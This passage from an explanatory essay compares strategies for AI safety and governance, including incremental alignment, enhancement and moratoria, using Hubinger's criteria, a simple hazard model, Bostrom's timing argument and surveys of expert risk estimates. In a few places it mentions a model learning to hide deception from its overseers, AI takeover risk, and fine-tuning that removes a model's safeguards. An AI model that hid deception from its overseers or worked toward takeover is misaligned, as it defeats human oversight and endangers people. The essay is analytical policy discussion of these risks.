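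A path can also do damage before it has properly begun. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. If it exempts national security, the work may move to military projects with less outside scrutiny. If campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't happen, people may ignore the next warning.

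### Hubinger's four tests for technical proposals

Earlier comparisons covered only some of these paths. In May 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked four questions about each proposal:

- **Outer alignment.** If the model really pursued the objective that its developers trained it on, would people like the result?
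- **Inner alignment.** Will training produce a model that pursues that objective, and not some other goal that happens to score well?
- **Training competitiveness.** Could a team with a reasonable lead afford this kind of training without losing the lead?
- **Performance competitiveness.** Could the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

Imitative amplification, one of the eleven proposals, shows how the tests work. A human answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the pair. The human then works with the improved model, and the process repeats. If this continued indefinitely, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so outer alignment depends on whether such a tree would give good answers. For inner alignment, a human working with the previous version has to inspect each new model and catch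 any deception before the model learns to hide it. Training is competitive if imitating people teaches a model quickly enough, which Hubinger thought likely for decision-making but not for fine motor control. Performance depends on whether people can break every hard problem into easier parts, so the proposal fails this last test if some problems need an insight that no tree of people can reproduce.

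The two competitiveness tests are meant to rule out proposals that are safe but useless. Doing nothing, for example, can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't stop anyone else from causing one.

Hubinger deliberately covered only ways of building advanced AI with machine learning. The paper leaves out coordination between governments, entirely different kinds of AI, and other technologies that might prevent a disaster, so it can't be used to rank enhancement or a treaty against the incremental path. A treaty that required every developer to slow down would make the paper's competitiveness tests much easier to pass, because developers could use a slow and expensive training method without losing the lead. The alignment tests would be just as hard. Kosoy's theory addresses the alignment tests but would fail the competitiveness tests in a race.

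### Three governance strategies

A later analysis takes up the coordination that Hubinger left out. It compares three strategies for governments:

- Under **cooperative development**, several companies and countries build AI under regulation and use it to strengthen the world's defences before dangerous systems spread. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued for a version that relies mainly on private developers.
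- Under **strategic advantage**, one country or a small alliance tries to build aligned AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the pressure to race is too strong for anything else to work.
- Under a **global moratorium**, governments halt development beyond some level of capability until they have reliable safeguards. MIRI supports this.

The analysis then varies the difficulty of alignment and the time until transformative AI. Difficulty is rated from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, existing training methods are enough. At 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. From 8 upwards, they need a fundamentally new approach, or the problem has no solution. The time until transformative AI counts as short if it is under 5 years and long if it is over 20.

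Cooperative development is the best path when there is plenty of time, however hard alignment is, because researchers may find a safer kind of AI before anyone builds a dangerous one. It does worst when time is very short, because each party then has too much to gain by racing. Strategic advantage looks better when time is fairly short and alignment is moderately hard. A moratorium is the only workable choice if alignment is very hard and there isn't plenty of time. It also becomes more appealing when time is extremely short, even if alignment is easy, because the world would have no chance to prepare for misuse.

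These results assume a reader who is indifferent between the strategies, and they treat all three as possible. The analysts consider cooperative development the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest, so a reader still has to weigh how well each strategy would work against how likely it is to be achieved. A half-successful moratorium may also leave the world worse off than no moratorium if it slows the most careful developers more than the others.

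The two variables are also less independent than a grid suggests, because a successful moratorium turns a short time into a long one. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years could support a moratorium now and cooperative development afterwards without inconsistency. Plan A is roughly this combination, with a slowdown instead of a complete halt.

### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how speed and reliability trade off. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that catastrophe arrives at a constant yearly rate *h* for as long as people are still working on a path. The path takes *T* years, and then works with probability *p*. Its chance of success is

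*S = p × e^(−hT)*

The second factor is the chance that no disaster happens before a path is ready. Suppose the incremental path takes 4 years and then has a 50% chance of working (*T* = 4, *p* = 0.5), while enhancement takes 25 years and then has an 80% chance (*T* = 25, *p* = 0.8). In about 25 years, a child conceived now would reach the age at which most researchers start.

| Yearly rate *h* | Incremental | Enhancement |
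|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

At a rate of 0.2, there is about an 18% chance of catastrophe each year, and enhancement almost never arrives in time. At 0.02, it is slightly ahead. The two scores are equal when

*h = ln(0.8 / 0.5) / (25 − 4) ≈ 0.022*

So the better path depends on whether the yearly danger is above or below about 2%.

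The crossing point depends heavily on *p*. If the incremental path has a 70% chance of working, enhancement is the better path only when *h* is below about 0.006. If it has a 10% chance, enhancement is better whenever *h* is below about 0.1. Two people who agree on the yearly danger and on how long enhancement takes could therefore still prefer different paths.

### What the illustration leaves out

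The most serious omission is that the paths don't all face the same *h*. Incremental developers may raise the danger themselves by making AI more capable and by giving rivals a reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposes, as an example, that companies need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, and that going at full speed carries a 75% risk of AI takeover. The forecasters stress that they are highly uncertain about both numbers.

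The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a model on this example to see how much of the danger comes from competition. Each of three companies gains by finishing first but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. If they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. These effects explain why a careful company can't reduce *h* much by itself, though their size depends on the guesses that went into the model.

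Suppose *h* is 0.2 in a race and 0.02 during a halt. Incremental work in the race scores 0.22, and enhancement during the halt scores 0.49. If people had to commit to one path, the halt would be the better choice only if governments had at least a 46% chance of securing it. If they can try for a halt and fall back on incremental work when they fail, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, as long as the attempt does little harm.

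The halt might also collapse. If it has an even chance of surviving each decade, it lasts the full 25 years less than a fifth of the time, and enhancement's score falls from 0.49 to about 0.09. If people can continue enhancement after a collapse, at the higher rate of danger, the score is about 0.14. Incremental work is ahead again in both cases. If enhancement can't continue after a collapse, the halt would need a nearly three-in-four chance of surviving each decade for enhancement to match incremental work.

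A constant yearly rate also fails to separate two sources of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from "step hazard", the danger of moving to a stronger one. State hazard accumulates over time, while step hazard depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long the rise takes. Developers who merely slow down therefore face more state hazard and the same step hazard, so they benefit only if safety research makes the later systems less dangerous. In the simple formula, state hazard belongs in *h*, and the step hazard of a path's own development belongs in *p*.

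Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan derives a figure from the AI Futures Project's example, in which a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The project also estimates that the US could delay for about a year before a rival caught up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's figure implies, no rule can keep the monthly risk under Gan's ceiling without a delay longer than that.

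Since research makes AI safer, *p* should also rise with time. Suppose one more year of incremental work would raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.6. At *h* = 0.02 the score rises from 0.46 to 0.54, so developers should wait. At *h* = 0.2 it stays at about 0.22, so waiting doesn't help. In general, waiting raises the score as long as *p* grows by a larger percentage each year than the danger lowers the score.

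Finally, the path most likely to succeed is not always the best place for one more researcher. Suppose that one more team would raise the incremental path's *p* only from 0.5 to 0.501, because thousands of people already work on it, but could bring enhancement forward by a year. At *h* = 0.2, the team would add about 0.00045 to the incremental path's chance of success and about 0.0012 to enhancement's, even though the incremental path is about forty times as likely to succeed. Carlsmith recommends thinking about the whole problem in this way. People can't change how technically difficult alignment is, only how well they respond to it. He would put effort wherever it improves that response most, and warns that insisting on safety in the worst case imaginable can draw people away from easier improvements. But he is also disturbed by how many approaches seem to imply that "our plan is to die"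 if the problem is hard.

### The cost of waiting

The formula counts only success and catastrophe, so it treats success in four years and success in forty years as equally good. Bostrom's paper is about why the timing matters. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million in ten years, and an aligned superintelligence might save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

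His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it goes well. The second figure is how long people would live if everyone always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If building superintelligence immediately carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

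People can also wait for AI to become safer, and in Bostrom's model the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because the risk either falls quickly or hardly falls at all. He expects the fastest progress soon after researchers have the finished system to study, before they release it. Under many assumptions, the best course in his model is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. That schedule would suit an incrementalist far better than someone who wants thirty years for enhancement.

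The result depends on counting only the interests of people alive today, a moral choice that Bostrom states openly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in his basic model is after about nine years, when the chance that everyone dies is still 32%. One critic compares such a launch to killing a large share of humanity so that the rest can prosper, and argues that the launch is worse because it could also prevent any future generations from existing. Someone who cares about those generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk further. Bostrom accepts that even very long delays can be best on that view, which he leaves for later work.

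Some delays might also have fairly small downsides. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development schedule while still putting all its spare computing power into safety. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 13% covers only AI services, so it leaves out the lives that superintelligence might have saved.

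### Which beliefs produce which ranking

Shah and colleagues expect fairly smooth progress, possibly reaching very capable AI by 2030, and doubt that one developer can achieve much by holding back. Under those assumptions, *h* is high whatever a careful company does, and only the incremental technical path is fast enough to matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares think present-day humans have almost no chance of aligning a superintelligence. If the incremental path's *p* is 0.01, enhancement is more likely to succeed even at *h* = 0.2, but each path then has only about a half-percent chance of success. That is a reason to reduce *h* before doing anything else, and they want a worldwide halt before enhancement. The treaty they propose has no end date, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually.

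Kosoy also distrusts the incremental path but is more hopeful about the mathematical one, which puts theory first and pursues human enhancement alongside it. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* argues that a competent civilisation would choose this path because it takes no unnecessary risks. Kosoy concedes that this doesn't prove the path is best for our civilisation.

Kokotajlo expects trustworthy AI researchers to speed up alignment enormously and thinks any international agreement may break down, so he favors Plan A. Someone with the same view of alignment but more faith in treaties would have less reason to hurry and might prefer a full shutdown. Aguirre comes close to supporting a permanent ban because he thinks many of the dangers would remain even if alignment were solved.

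Surveys show how widely opinions differ, but not who is right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that in a survey of thousands of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Gan cites medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. People who work on AI safety are more worried. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100, and a mean of 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033. The organisers had invited people who already took these risks seriously, which probably explains part of the gap in risk estimates.

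None of these percentages can simply replace *h* in the formula. Hardly anyone expects the danger to be spread evenly over the years. If it were, a 25% risk by 2100 would give a yearly rate of only 0.004, which would strongly favour enhancement. The AI Futures Project's 75% in 18 months corresponds to a yearly rate of about 0.92, at which even a four-year path succeeds only about 1% of the time. An overall estimate of doom also combines the danger of waiting with the chance that alignment fails, and people need to know which is larger before they can choose a path.

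Many people in the AI industry want at least the option of slowing down. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. People who disagree about how hard alignment is could all sign it if they thought the ability to slow down might be needed.

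### What alignment would leave unsolved

A path can achieve its goal and still leave the world in danger. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic problem is the power superintelligence confers, whether humans or runaway machines wield it. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could kill most of humanity and is cheap and simple enough for a small group to make. Nobody knows of one yet, but a superintelligence might find one within years. Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and made chemical weapons in the hope of bringing about an apocalypse. It killed dozens of people, and a similar group with expert help might kill far more.

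An aligned AI could refuse to help such a group. But companies, armies and open-source developers will disagree about what an AI should refuse to do, and people can remove its safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic viruses.

Nielsen argues that alignment research may have made extinction more likely. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, which helped start the current AI race. He would prefer people to strengthen governments, institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

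That argument is strong against the idea that alignment is all anyone needs. It is weaker against alignment research itself, because its strength depends on how much more slowly companies would have moved without that research. If they would have found another way to make their products acceptable a year later, the research gave some protection against takeover and sped them up by only a year. Nielsen's own critique of the essay also offers a more hopeful precedent: people in 5000 BCE would probably have expected disaster if they had learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but laws and institutions improved as well. He thinks it would be foolish to assume that they will improve fast enough this time.

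Dickens's longer list of what he calls post-alignment problems includes misuse, permanent mass unemployment, people gradually losing influence to AI systems, the treatment of AIs that may have feelings, and serious moral mistakes that powerful AI makes permanent. Getting even one of these wrong could be catastrophic. Dickens doesn't expect ordinary research to solve them within a decade, because philosophers have made little progress on similar questions in 300 years and companies have less reason to work on them than on alignment. On balance he favours a pause, though he doubts governments will agree to one or that people would use the time well.

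A commenter replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any of these problems that humans could. Dickens's worry is that AI will probably get good at improving itself before it gets good at philosophy, because developers can measure progress in AI research much more easily. The reply therefore works better under Plan A, where people would hold AI at human level for years, than in a race.

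Each path would leave a different part of this list for later:

- **Incremental.** If it works, a few companies could control aligned systems far more capable than anyone else's. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A doubted that a government which believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and a takeover by the state would concentrate power further.
- **Theory-first.** A proof that an AI serves its user doesn't make the user's aims good.
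- **Enhancement.** Nielsen thinks it would make dangerous discoveries more likely, since abler people can find recipes for ruin too. It might also supply the philosophers Dickens wants.
- **Slowdown.** It would give people time to work on the whole list, but governments would spend that time with unusual powers to monitor and restrict AI.
- **Permanent ban.** People would still have the AI systems that already exist and could still misuse them. They would also face engineered diseases, nuclear war and ageing without help from anything more capable.
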